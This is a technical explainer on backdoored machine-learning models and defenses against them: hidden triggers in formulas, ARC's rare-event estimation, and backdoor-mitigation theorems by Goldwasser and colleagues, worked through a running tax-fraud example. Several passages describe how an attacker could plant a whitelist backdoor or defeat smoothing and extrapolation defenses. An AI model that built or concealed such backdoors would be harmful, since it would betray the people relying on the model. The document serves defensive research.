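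$$f^*=\big(\cdots((x_1\vee x_nx_2)\,x_2\vee x_nx_3)\,x_3\vee\cdots\vee x_nx_{n-1}\big)\,x_{n-1},$$

where $\vee$ means OR. The two formulas disagree on exactly one input, in which every bit is 1 except the last. But for random inputs, every gate in $f^*$ receives every possible combination at least one time in eight.

The formula passes a single bit along a chain, and how the bit changes depends on $x_n$. If $x_n$ is 1, the bit after each link is the latest variable, $x_k$, so it is 1 half the time. If $x_n$ is 0, the bit stays 1 only as long as every variable so far has been 1. On the trigger, the bit is 1 throughout the chain while $x_n$ is 0, which almost never happens. Each gate receives only part of this pattern, and that part is common because it also occurs when $x_n$ is 1.

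Algebra makes the trigger visible again. The formula is equivalent to

$$x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}\;\vee\;x_nx_{n-1}.$$

With 41 variables, the first term equals 1 on only about one random input in a trillion, so a defender who checked this version would notice the trigger immediately. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a mechanistic defense for formulas might begin by rewriting them. They don't give a general method for finding a revealing version, and an attacker would presumably try to choose a formula that is hard to rewrite this way.

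### Are shallow circuits defendable?

Christiano and colleagues pose an open question about formulas like Read's. They ask whether polynomial-size Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth, which can compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, are efficiently defendable. In such a circuit with $n$ input bits, the number of gates on any path from input to output is at most a constant times $\log n$. With 1,000 input bits and a constant of 5, that is about 50 gates.

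If this class were defendable, it would be the natural example that Christiano and colleagues lack of a class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. Kearns and Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can learn it if computing discrete cube roots is hard. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) constructs pseudorandom functions within the class under several other assumptions, including that efficient algorithms cannot distinguish noisy sums of secret bits from random bits. If any of these constructions is secure, learning is infeasible even for someone who can query the function on chosen inputs.

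But this does not settle whether the class is defendable, since the random-oracle example shows that a class can be defendable and still too hard to learn. The proof for general circuits doesn't settle it either, because the attacker's obfuscated circuit would have to be shallow. The question appears to still be open as of December 2026.

### Estimating rare events from structure

A mechanistic defense for neural networks would need to tell how unusual a network's internal activity is. Random sampling cannot measure the frequency of something that happens once in a trillion inputs. Much of ARC's recent work is on estimating such frequencies from the network's structure.

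ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with an AI system that causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. Suppose each condition holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Measuring that directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

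ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure, roughly no longer than the list of its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The explanation need not make sense to a human, but the algorithm would have to be "mechanistic," deducing its estimate from the structure. ARC acknowledges it has no formal definition of that term, so the conjecture is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

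In 2025 ARC reported an algorithm that matches sampling on one simple problem, estimating the volume of a region enclosed by randomly placed flat boundaries. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) then covered multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), neural networks made of fully connected layers. For wide networks with random initial weights, its method estimated the expected loss substantially more efficiently than sampling, in theory and in experiments. These networks were untrained, so they had no learned behavior and no backdoors. But the method also produces estimates for rare events, which a trigger detector would need.

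In 2026 Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director to work on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment. His post *Returning to ARC* describes two assumptions behind the plan. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network to produce the behavior. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

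## How can a backdoor be removed without being found?

A defender can sometimes neutralize a backdoor by never relying on the suspect model's answer to any particular input. Or Zamir, one of the researchers who developed the undetectable backdoors of 2022, compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues formalize the idea in a theorem, using work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes.

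### A calculator with bugs

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 10,000, which means it keeps only the last four digits. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. A user wants to know 595 + 1,431 but can't tell whether the program gets this sum right. The user picks a random number, say 7,208, and runs the program three times:

1. Add 7,208 to 595, which gives 7,803.
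2. Subtract 7,208 from 1,431, which gives 4,223 (that is, −5,777 plus 10,000).
3. Add the two results, which gives 2,026 after dropping the fifth digit.

The random number cancels out, so the answer is right if the program makes no mistake in any of the three steps. That happens about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the majority answer. With 101 tries, the right answer fails to get a majority about 1% of the time, and with 301 tries, less than 0.01% of the time.

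The user never looks for the bugs. The procedure is the same whether or not the program gets 595 + 1,431 wrong, and it almost never runs the program on that sum. It works because addition is random self-reducible, meaning that the answer on any input can be computed from answers on random inputs.

This version protects against accidental errors but not against Eve. The first step always adds something to 595, so Eve could make the program's answer one too high whenever the first number is 595. Only one addition in 10,000 would be wrong, but nearly every try would give 2,027, and the wrong answer would win the vote.

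*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) describes a correction that also works when errors are placed on purpose. The program should compute a parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. To find the parity of an input $x$, the user draws a random input $y$ and forms $x+y$ by flipping each bit of $x$ where $y$ has a 1. The parities of $y$ and $x+y$ add up to the parity of $x$, modulo 2.

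Whatever $x$ is, $y$ and $x+y$ are each equally likely to be any input. So if the program errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, each try is right with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$, for every $x$ and wherever the errors are. An attacker who can spoil at most 1% of inputs can't push the success rate of a try below 98% on any input.

### What counts as a clean model

A parity has one right answer for each input, but many different fraud models are accurate on average, and a backdoor attack amounts to choosing one of them maliciously. The mitigator replaces Eve's choice with a canonical one. In the formal definition by Goldwasser and colleagues, every task in a known family must have a distribution $\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}$ of clean models such that, for every suspect model $f$ with error at most $\varepsilon_0$,

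$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathcal G_f,\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}\big)\le\mu(s)\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr_{g\sim\mathcal G_f}[\text{error}(g)\le\varepsilon_1]\ge1-\mu(s).$$

Here $\mathcal G_f$ is the distribution of the mitigator's output when it receives $f$, TV is total variation distance, and $\mu(s)$ is negligible in a security parameter $s$ that the defender can raise by doing more work. In Vafa's equivalent description, a simulator that never sees Eve's model could produce almost the same outputs. The simulator only has to exist and may be very slow. If it were fast, the IRS could run it instead of relying on Eve.

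Total variation security covers every event the IRS might care about. If $\mu(s)$ is $2^{-40}$, the probability that the cleaned model approves Smith's filing is within about one in a trillion of its canonical value, whichever accurate model Eve sends. The same limit applies to the probability that at least half the people on Eve's whitelist pass, and it holds however much computing power she has.

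Goldwasser and colleagues compare their reasoning to the case for differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people. A person can safely contribute data if every published result would be nearly as likely without it. Likewise, the IRS doesn't need to worry about what Eve put in her model if every output would be nearly as likely with a different model.

Differential privacy limits the ratio between the two probabilities, but usually lets them differ noticeably. With a privacy parameter of 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of an outcome from 50% to about 55%. Differential privacy has to allow some influence, because statistics that didn't depend on anyone's data would be useless. A mitigator can meet a much stricter limit if the information it needs is the same in every accurate model.

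The guarantee depends on the suspect model being accurate and the task belonging to the known family. The IRS can check the first condition but usually has to assume the second. Goldwasser and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that Eve controls the model but not the relationship between filings and fraud. They do not have a general description of the tasks that allow secure mitigation, so they prove that it is possible for one family at a time.

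### Is a canonical model safe enough?

The mitigator's output is derived from a model that Eve supplied, but Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the IRS should still trust it if the IRS would trust a model from the canonical distribution and does not care about differences too small for the chosen distance to capture. The second condition is hard to dispute when the distance is total variation, because no test could reliably distinguish the output's distribution from the canonical one.

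The first condition is more questionable. The formal definition requires the canonical distribution to be independent of Eve's model, but not to be fair or harmless. A procedure that replaced every accurate model with the same accurate but biased one would satisfy this definition. The IRS therefore has to examine how the canonical model is produced. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that it could be the output of an honest training run or a random choice among all sufficiently accurate models.

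Even an honest training run produces a bad model if the data are bad. If Eve also supplied the labeled filings that the mitigator uses, she could influence the canonical model. Vafa compares this to secure computation between parties who don't trust each other. Cryptography can force a cheater to follow the protocol, but the cheater can still choose their own inputs or quit. Eve chooses an input when she supplies the training data, and she in effect quits if she delivers a model that fails the accuracy check.

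Eve may also be able to predict some of the clean model's mistakes. She could train a good model of her own, guess which fraudulent filings the canonical model would approve, and sell that knowledge. But any other expert could do the same, and Eve couldn't choose whose fraudulent filings would be approved. The definition requires removing the special influence that a backdoor gives her over the model, but it doesn't require that the resulting model be impossible to fool.

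### Writing a classifier as a sum of parities

The first family of tasks that Goldwasser and colleagues cover consists of functions with a simple description in terms of parities. Suppose a filing consists of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and all combinations are equally likely. The model also answers $+1$ or $-1$. For any set $S$ of questions, the parity function $\chi_S$ multiplies the answers in $S$ together. Every function $f$ is a weighted sum of these parities in exactly one way:

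$$f(x)=\sum_S\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x),\qquad \hat f(S)=\mathbb E_x[f(x)\chi_S(x)].$$

Each weight $\hat f(S)$ is a Fourier coefficient of $f$ and measures how well the parity $\chi_S$ predicts $f$. If $\chi_S$ agrees with $f$ on 75% of filings, the coefficient is $0.75-0.25=0.5$, and if it agrees on half of them, the coefficient is 0. For a function that only takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1 (Parseval's identity).

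A function is $\tau$-heavy if every coefficient is either zero or at least $\tau$ in absolute value. By Parseval's identity, a $\tau$-heavy function with values $\pm1$ has at most $1/\tau^2$ nonzero coefficients.

An example is a rule that flags a filing when at least two of three warning signs are present. This is the majority function on three inputs, and its expansion is

$$\mathrm{MAJ}_3(x)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

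If the first two signs are present ($+1$) and the third is absent ($-1$), the terms are $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, so the rule flags the filing. Only four of the $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible sets of questions have nonzero coefficients, each of magnitude $\tfrac12$, so the function is $\tfrac12$-heavy.

### A list that Eve cannot change

The global mitigator for heavy functions works in three steps:

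1. Query the suspect model to find the sets with large Fourier coefficients. Keep the list of sets and discard the values of the coefficients.
2. Estimate each listed coefficient again from clean labeled samples, by averaging $\chi_S(x)\cdot y$ over samples with input $x$ and true answer $y$.
3. Output the sign of the resulting weighted sum of parities.

Suppose the majority rule is always right and Eve's model is wrong on 0.1% of filings. She can reverse the answers on any 1,048 of the 1,048,576 possible filings, perhaps to clear everyone on a whitelist. Each Fourier coefficient is an average over all filings, and reversing one answer changes one term of the average by 2. So Eve can shift a coefficient by at most $2\times0.001=0.002$.

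| | Correct rule | Eve's model, for any choice of errors |
|---|---|---|
| The four coefficients in the rule, in absolute value | 0.5 | 0.498 to 0.502 |
| All the other coefficients, in absolute value | 0 | At most 0.002 |

The mitigator lists every set whose coefficient is at least $2\tau/3$, or 0.333, and no set whose coefficient is below $\tau/2$, or 0.25. It may or may not list a set whose coefficient is in between, but Eve's model has no such sets. The list therefore contains the same four sets whichever filings she chose.

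To find the large coefficients, the mitigator uses an algorithm that Goldreich and Levin published in 1989 for cryptography. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes the algorithm's task as finding every parity that agrees with a function noticeably more than half the time. Checking each set separately would be feasible with 20 questions but not with 100. As *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) explains, the algorithm instead estimates the sum of squared coefficients for a group of sets and discards the group if the sum is too small.

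For the majority rule, the algorithm first separates the sets that include question 1 from those that don't. Each group has a sum of about $\tfrac12$, so it keeps both. It then splits each group by question 2, and so on. After question 3, four groups remain, each with a sum of about $\tfrac14$. In every later split, one half of each group has a sum near zero, and the algorithm drops that half. By the end it has examined 150 groups and found the four sets. Eve cannot mislead the search, because her errors add at most 0.004 to the sum of a group whose sum should be zero.

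Estimating these sums requires carefully chosen queries. After question 3, for example, the algorithm queries pairs of filings that have unrelated answers to the first three questions and identical answers to the other 17. Two random filings match on those 17 answers only once in 131,072 tries, so someone with only a set of labeled filings would find few such pairs. With 100 questions, they would find practically none. Eve's model is valuable to the IRS because it labels any filing the IRS submits, including these pairs. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) uses a version of the algorithm whose running time, for a fixed threshold, grows only slightly faster than the number of questions.

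The second step is necessary because Eve can't change the list but can still influence the coefficients slightly. A model that used her coefficients could be wrong on a filing where the weighted sum is close to zero. The mitigator instead gets the coefficients from clean samples. Security follows because Eve's model then affects the output only through the list, which is the same for every accurate model except for the negligible chance that the search fails.

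In the majority example, 1,000 clean samples are plenty. The true weighted sum is always $+1$ or $-1$, so if each of the four estimates is off by less than 0.25, the estimated sum has the correct sign. The cleaned model then agrees with the majority rule on every filing, including all 1,048 that Eve altered. With 1,000 samples, the chance that any estimate is off by more than 0.25 is below one in a trillion. In general, the number of clean samples depends on the desired accuracy, the security parameter and $\tau$, but not on the number of questions.

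The true answers only need to be close to a heavy function. If they don't match it exactly, the mitigator still produces a model close to that function, but ignores the exceptions. The clean model may therefore flag an honest taxpayer whose filing is an exception, even if Eve's model was right about them.

### How accurate the suspect model must be

The theorem requires the suspect model and some $\tau$-heavy function $h$ to each have a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$ against the true answers. The model and $h$ are therefore close to each other, and by Parseval's identity no coefficient differs between them by more than $\tau/3$. A coefficient that is at least $\tau$ in $h$ is then at least $2\tau/3$ in the suspect model, and one that is zero in $h$ is at most $\tau/3$, so the list is always right.

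If the permitted error were as large as $\tau^2$, Eve could erase a coefficient. Suppose the true answer is a risk score, $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, which depends equally on two warning signs. Eve could deliver either $\tfrac12x_1$ or $\tfrac12x_2$. Both have a mean squared error of $\tfrac14$, which equals $\tau^2$, so both would pass the accuracy check. The search would find only the warning sign Eve left in the model, and the IRS would ignore the other. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that going beyond $\tau^2$, if it is possible at all, would take new ideas.

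A version proved for models that answer only yes or no allows the suspect model to be wrong on up to $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs. For the majority rule, this limit is about 0.17%, so Eve's 0.1% is within it. The cleaned model's error is guaranteed to be at most slightly more than four times the error permitted in the suspect model.

This limit is stricter than necessary for yes-or-no answers. If Eve's model and the heavy function are each wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of inputs, they disagree on at most $2\varepsilon_0$, and their coefficients differ by at most $4\varepsilon_0$. An error of up to $\tau/12$ therefore keeps each difference within $\tau/3$, as the proof requires. For the majority rule, this raises the limit from 0.17% to about 4.2%. The risk-score example is consistent with this higher limit because it relies on answers between $-1$ and $+1$.

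The model in the original story misclassifies 10% of filings, which exceeds both limits. No coefficient can exceed 1, so $(\tau/12)^2$ is at most 0.7% and $\tau/12$ is at most 8.3%. The IRS would need a much more accurate model to use this cleaning method.

### When removal is faster than learning

For some tasks, no mitigator is substantially faster than training a new model on clean data. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that their method saves time for functions of degree $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of questions and the logarithm is to base 2. A function's degree is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. The majority rule has degree 3, and a decision tree has degree at most its depth.

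This class also contains the $\log n$-juntas. A $k$-junta is a function that depends on only $k$ of its $n$ inputs, such as a fraud rule that uses 10 questions out of 1,024. A learner who doesn't know which 10 matter has many combinations to consider. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the fastest known method that uses only uniformly random examples takes about $n^{0.6k}$ steps, or around $10^{18}$ for the fraud rule. With queries, the time is polynomial in $n$ and $2^k$, which are both 1,024 here.

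Theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn $\log n$-juntas from random examples alone. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) calls finding a substantially faster algorithm a major open problem, three decades after Blum and Langley posed the learning task. The advantage of mitigation over learning therefore depends on a conjecture, though much effort has failed to refute it.

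The mitigator runs in polynomial time because functions of degree $d$ with values $\pm1$ cannot have very small nonzero coefficients. When $d=\log n$, every nonzero coefficient is at least $2/n$, so the function is $2/n$-heavy. However, the suspect model must be extremely accurate. With 1,024 questions, $\tau$ is $1/512$, and the published limit allows only one wrong answer in about 38 million. Checking that the model meets this limit would take tens of millions of labeled filings, since a smaller sample would probably contain no errors even if the model were somewhat worse than allowed. The looser limit of $\tau/12$ would allow one wrong answer in 6,144, which could be checked with tens of thousands of filings.

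The theorem also assumes that all combinations of answers are equally likely. Real tax filings violate this assumption, because anyone who reports a spouse's income will almost certainly also report being married. Checking the assumption may take as much work as the mitigator saves. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) considers learners that must verify their assumption about the inputs as well as learn a $k$-junta from imperfect labels. If a standard problem about noisy parities is as hard as theorists believe, such a learner needs time $n^{\Omega(k)}$ even with queries, so the exponent grows at least in proportion to $k$.

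Measuring the cleaned model's accuracy on new filings would not show the IRS whether Eve had chosen the model's answer about Smith. If the assumption is false, two accurate models from Eve could lead to two different lists, and the resulting cleaned models could both do well on average while disagreeing about Smith.

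## Can a single answer be cleaned without cleaning the whole model?

A defender can clean a single answer if the true answers are close to a linear function of the input, or to a polynomial of low degree. A local mitigator takes one filing, even one that Eve chose, and returns the answer a clean model would give, without producing that model. Goldwasser and colleagues built one for nearly linear tasks. It needs no labeled filings, and the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on how much information each filing contains. However, small errors in the suspect model can become much larger errors in the cleaned answer.

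### Close enough to clean

These mitigators work on models that output numbers. Suppose Eve's model estimates each taxpayer's unpaid tax from $n$ numbers in the filing, scaled so that filings are spread evenly through an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1. The IRS wouldn't care whether the answer is \$500.00 or \$500.01, so the security definition allows a tolerance. If the suspect model is off by more than $\delta_0$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the mitigator's answer $y^*$ must satisfy, for every input $x^*$,

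$$\Pr\big[\,|y^*-g^{\text{ideal}}(x^*)|>\delta_1\,\big]\le\mu(s),$$

where $g^{\text{ideal}}$ is the canonical function and $\mu(s)$ is negligible.

Within the tolerance $\delta_1$, Eve may still control the answer completely. If the IRS audits everyone above some cutoff, she could push Smith from just above it to just below. The IRS can limit this control with random rounding, adding a random offset to the answer and then rounding down to a multiple of, say, $10\delta_1$. Two answers within $\delta_1$ of each other then round differently at most 10% of the time, so Eve can shift the probability of any outcome by only about 10 percentage points. But the rounded answer may be off by up to $11\delta_1$.

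### Why the classical split fails

For a linear function, $f(x^*)=f(u)+f(x^*-u)$, so one can try to compute $f(x^*)$ by drawing a random $u$ and adding the model's answers at $u$ and $x^*-u$. The self-correcting calculator used a similar split, and its numbers always stayed in range because they wrapped around at 10,000. Points in a ball don't wrap around, so $x^*-u$ can fall outside the ball, where the model's answers are not guaranteed to be accurate. With $n=100$ and $x^*$ halfway between the center and the edge, this happens about 99% of the time.

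The remaining 1% of draws don't help either, because they all land in a region that depends on $x^*$ and makes up only about 1% of the ball. Eve could corrupt that whole region with little effect on the model's average accuracy.

### Two random points on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues instead use correlated sampling, which produces two points that are each uniformly distributed but lie on a straight line with $x^*$:

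1. Draw a point $x$ uniformly from the ball.
2. Draw a line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of the ball, and pick a second point $x'$ on it.
3. Query the model at $x$ and $x'$.
4. Extend the straight line through these two answers back to $x^*$.
5. Repeat with many new pairs and take the median.

If $x$ and $x'$ are at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x^*$, the estimate in the fourth step is

$$\frac{r\,f(x')-r'f(x)}{r-r'}.$$

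This is exact if the model is exactly linear at both points.

An easy mistake in the second step is to pick $x'$ uniformly along the line. Suppose $x^*$ is the center of the ball, so the line is a radius. Half of the points picked this way would be within distance $\tfrac12$ of the center. But with $n=100$, that inner ball contains only $2^{-100}$ of the total volume, or about one part in $10^{30}$. Eve could corrupt all of it without measurably increasing the overall error, and this would spoil half the pairs.

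The correct density for the distance $r$ from $x^*$ is $nr^{n-1}/t^n$, where $t$ is the length of the line. Lines through random points fan out from $x^*$, so the region around each line is a thin cone with its tip at $x^*$, and most of a cone's volume is at the wide end. A uniform choice of distance would suit a thin tube instead. With $n=100$ and $x^*$ at the center, half of all points are between 0.986 and 0.997 from the center.

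Because each point is uniform on its own, a model that is badly wrong on 1% of inputs spoils at most 2% of pairs, whichever $x^*$ Eve chose. A few spoiled pairs could change an average by any amount, but they barely move a median. The mitigator also discards pairs whose points are too close together, since extending a line through two nearly identical points greatly magnifies any error. With many dimensions, about 78% of pairs pass this test, although the proof relies on only an eighth of them.

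The procedure uses $320s$ pairs and fails with probability at most $4e^{-s}$. With $s=20$, it makes 12,800 queries and has a failure probability below one in 100 million, whether a filing contains a hundred numbers or a million. Training a linear model from scratch would require at least on the order of $n$ labeled filings.

### The loss of accuracy

Extrapolation multiplies errors by a factor of order $n$. In 100 dimensions, two typical points might be at distances 0.986 and 0.997 from $x^*$. The gap between them is about a ninetieth of the distance back to $x^*$, so if the answer at one point is 0.001 too high and the answer at the other is 0.001 too low, the estimate at $x^*$ is off by about 0.18.

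The theorem guarantees that the cleaned answer has an error of at most $\delta$ if the suspect model and some linear function are both within $\delta/(20n)$ of the true answers on at least 99% of inputs. If $n=100$ and both are within 0.001 on those inputs, $\delta$ is 2. For a model that works in thousands of dollars, this means that accuracy to within \$1 on 99% of filings guarantees a cleaned answer only to within \$2,000.

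That bound is pessimistic, but Eve can still exploit the extrapolation. To raise the answer at the center, she can add an error that falls steadily with distance, from $+0.001$ at distance 0.955 to $-0.001$ at the edge. About 99% of the ball lies in that shell, so her model still looks accurate. But every pair of points now has the same false slope, and extending it to the center gives an answer 0.043 too high. Taking the median doesn't help, because every pair gives the same wrong answer.

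With only $n = 100$ numbers per filing, the IRS could probably do better than the local method by querying Eve's model at several thousand random points and fitting a linear function with a method that tolerates outliers. If two linear functions are close on most of the ball, their difference at any point in it is at most about $\sqrt n$ times the typical difference, which here is a factor of 10. The local method saves queries mainly when $n$ is very large, but with a million numbers per filing, it requires the suspect model to be accurate to one twenty-millionth of the tolerance.

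### Using labels to correct the slope

A few labeled samples can reveal a false slope like Eve's. The improved mitigator compares the suspect model's answers with the labels, estimates how far the slope shifts the extrapolated answer, and subtracts that shift. It estimates the shift from one pair of points and applies the correction to another, so the remaining errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative.

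It then takes the median of each of many batches of results and averages those medians. The more common method, which averages within batches and then takes the median, can fail here. If a third of the values are arbitrary, most batches of two or more contain at least one, and a single extreme value ruins a batch's average.

This version requires benign noise in the true answers, meaning small random errors that are symmetric around zero and unrelated to the input. Its answers are then unbiased, so Eve can make the answer for Smith more variable but can't make it too high or too low on average. With about $\sqrt n\ln n$ labeled samples and large enough $n$, an error of $\delta/n$ in the suspect model becomes at most $\delta/n^{1/10}$, instead of growing by the full factor of $n$.

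By the theorem's formula, "large enough" means $n$ above roughly $10^{51}$. More labels reduce the error at smaller $n$, but the proof's bound on the chance of failure doesn't fall below 1% until there are about 6 million labels. The method may perform much better than its proof guarantees, but an agency with 6 million labeled filings could fit its own linear model instead.

### Polynomials

The same idea works for a polynomial of degree $d$. The mitigator picks $d+1$ points on a line through $x^*$, each uniformly distributed on its own, and fits a one-variable polynomial through the model's answers at those points.

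| | Basic linear | Linear with benign noise | Polynomial of degree $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | $640s$ | $2s$ | $(d+1)s$ |
| Labeled samples | None | $s$ | None |
| Suspect model's error on most inputs | $\delta/(20n)$ | $\delta/n$ | $\delta/\big(4(80nd^2)^d\big)$ |
| Error of the cleaned answer | $\delta$ | $\big(\tfrac1n+\tfrac{\ln s}{s^{1/4}}\big)\delta$ | $\delta$ |

The error now grows by a factor of $O(nd^2)^d$. For a quadratic function of 100 numbers, the bound is about 4 billion.

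Some loss of this kind is inevitable for any defender who wants the true answer at every point. In 100 dimensions, the function that is 0 everywhere and the quadratic $1-\|x\|^2$ differ by at most 0.1 on 99.5% of the ball, but at the center one is 0 and the other is 1. A suspect model that always answers 0 is accurate whichever function is the true one, so the defender cannot tell from its answers which value is right at the center. Goldwasser and colleagues extend this argument to show that the loss must grow at least as fast as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $d$.

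### Averaging over nearby inputs

Randomized smoothing is a more familiar way to clean one answer at a time. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed a version in 2022 as a defense against their own undetectable backdoors. For a model $h$ with answers between $-1$ and $1$, Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ gives a smoothed model $\tilde h$ with

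$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

For any model, however maliciously it was built, a small enough change to the input cannot change the smoothed answer much. About 106,000 queries are enough to estimate that answer to within 0.01 with 99% probability, regardless of how many dimensions the input has.

The smoothed model is also accurate if inputs are uniformly distributed and the true answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Smoothing then adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Resisting larger changes to the input is hard because it requires a larger $\sigma$, which raises this bound. For example, if $d=10{,}000$, $L=0.001$, and Eve's key moves inputs by a distance of 10, the defender needs $\sigma\approx154$ to keep the answer from changing by more than 0.25. The bound on the added error is then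 about 31, which is meaningless for answers between $-1$ and $1$.

Goldwasser and colleagues warned that an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can plan for larger changes, and that error-correcting codes could make the signature backdoor survive the noise. Collins and colleagues did not test smoothing on their implementation of the Fourier-feature backdoor.

Smoothing also fails against a whitelist. Eve can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighborhood of Smith's filing, so that averaging over nearby inputs returns her answer. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius $\tfrac12$ around the filing makes up at most a $2^{-100}$ fraction of all inputs, so corrupting it doesn't measurably reduce the model's accuracy. The local mitigator resists this attack because it queries points across the whole region. But distant answers are useful only if they determine the answer at $x^*$, so the local mitigator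 needs a linear or polynomial task, while smoothing needs only a function that changes gradually.

Other researchers have extended smoothing to the training process. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) showed that this can guarantee robustness to backdoors in theory, but found that existing methods had limited effectiveness. *RAB* (2020) also smooths over both training and test inputs. For language models, *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds noise to the model's parameters and to test inputs, but its guarantee holds only for triggers below a certain size. A defender who receives a finished model from Eve cannot smooth the training that produced it.

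### How far this is from real networks

Image and language models do not fit the assumptions behind the local mitigators. Images with uniformly random pixel values look like static, so the mitigator would query an image classifier only on inputs it was never meant to handle. Prompts don't lie on straight lines. There is also no reason to think that a low-degree polynomial of a picture's pixels can closely approximate whether it shows a cat.

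The defender has to assume something about the distribution of inputs. Feldman proved in 2009 that queries give essentially no advantage to a learner that must handle imperfect labels and every possible input distribution. A mitigator that must handle the same conditions would therefore have almost no advantage over training a new model, because even a suspect model that answered every query correctly would provide only those answers.

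Existing tools for image models clean the input instead. *BDFirewall* (2025) describes ZIP, which distorts an image to destroy any trigger and then restores the lost content with a diffusion model, and SampDetox, which disrupts triggers with noise. According to the paper, existing methods remove triggers incompletely and use too much computation. *SemPurify* (2026) adds that such transformations can change the meaning of the image. TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), only needs to query the model, but it searches for the trigger and so is not oblivious. None of these methods would help with a whitelist, because Smith's filing contains no added pattern to remove.

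Goldwasser and colleagues propose looking for broader families of tasks that are common in real data and allow similar corrections. They also suggest using the suspect model's weights, or assuming that it is a neural network of a particular design, instead of relying on queries alone.

The closest recent work automates the search for corrections. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, combined a language model with regression and algebra tools and found random self-reductions for 64 of 80 mathematical functions. A simpler version of their system found the first known one for the sigmoid, a function that many neural networks apply to their internal signals. If $a=\sigma(r)$ and $b=\sigma(x+r)$ for a random number $r$, the reduction is equivalent to

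$$\sigma(x)=\frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a)+a(1-b)}.$$

With this formula, a user can recover the sigmoid at any $x$ from its values at $r$ and $x+r$, even if the program that computes it fails at $x$. If $x$ is limited to a bounded interval, $x+r$ can fall outside it, just as $x^*-u$ did in the ball. These functions are known formulas used as building blocks of networks, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have found a comparable correction for a whole trained image or language model. Correcting the sigmoids inside Eve's network would not remove her backdoor, because the whitelist can be stored in the weights even when every sigmoid is computed correctly.

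## Is neutralizing a trigger easier than detecting it?

For classifiers, neutralizing a trigger is no easier than detecting it if neutralizing means giving the correct answer. Neutralizing can be easier if a task has many acceptable answers, or if the defender accepts a clean answer that may differ from the original one. Neither ability lets the defender determine whether a model contains a backdoor.

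### What a clean answer reveals

In the random-trigger game with yes-or-no answers, detecting a trigger and recovering the original model's answer are the same problem. The learning-and-voting defense detects triggers by recovering the original answer, but if the IRS already knew that Eve had altered an answer, it could reverse hers to get the original. A strategy that wins 99% of rounds can therefore recover the original answer in 99% of rounds, and vice versa. With ten possible labels, recovering the original answer still lets a defender detect a trigger, but a defender who only detects the trigger doesn't know which of the nine other labels is the original.

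Outside the game, reversing flagged answers would be a bad idea because triggers are rare. Suppose one filing in a billion contains a trigger, and a detector catches 99% of triggers but also flags 1% of ordinary filings. Out of a billion filings, it would flag about 10 million, of which at most one or two would contain a trigger. Nearly all the reversed answers would be ones Eve hadn't tampered with.

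A canonical answer gives much less information than the original one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this perhaps the most important difference between their goal and that of Christiano and colleagues. If Eve's model and the canonical model are each wrong on 10% of filings, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18%, so a disagreement about Smith is weak evidence of tampering. Agreement isn't conclusive either, because the canonical model might also wrongly clear Smith. The IRS gets an answer that Eve didn't choose but doesn't learn whether she altered hers.

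Even a perfect cleaned model would not show whether Eve had cheated. In the majority-rule example, the IRS could compare her model with the cleaned one on all 1,048,576 possible filings and list the 1,048 that hers gets wrong. But an honest model with the same accuracy would also get 1,048 wrong, so the list would not show whether anyone had chosen the errors.

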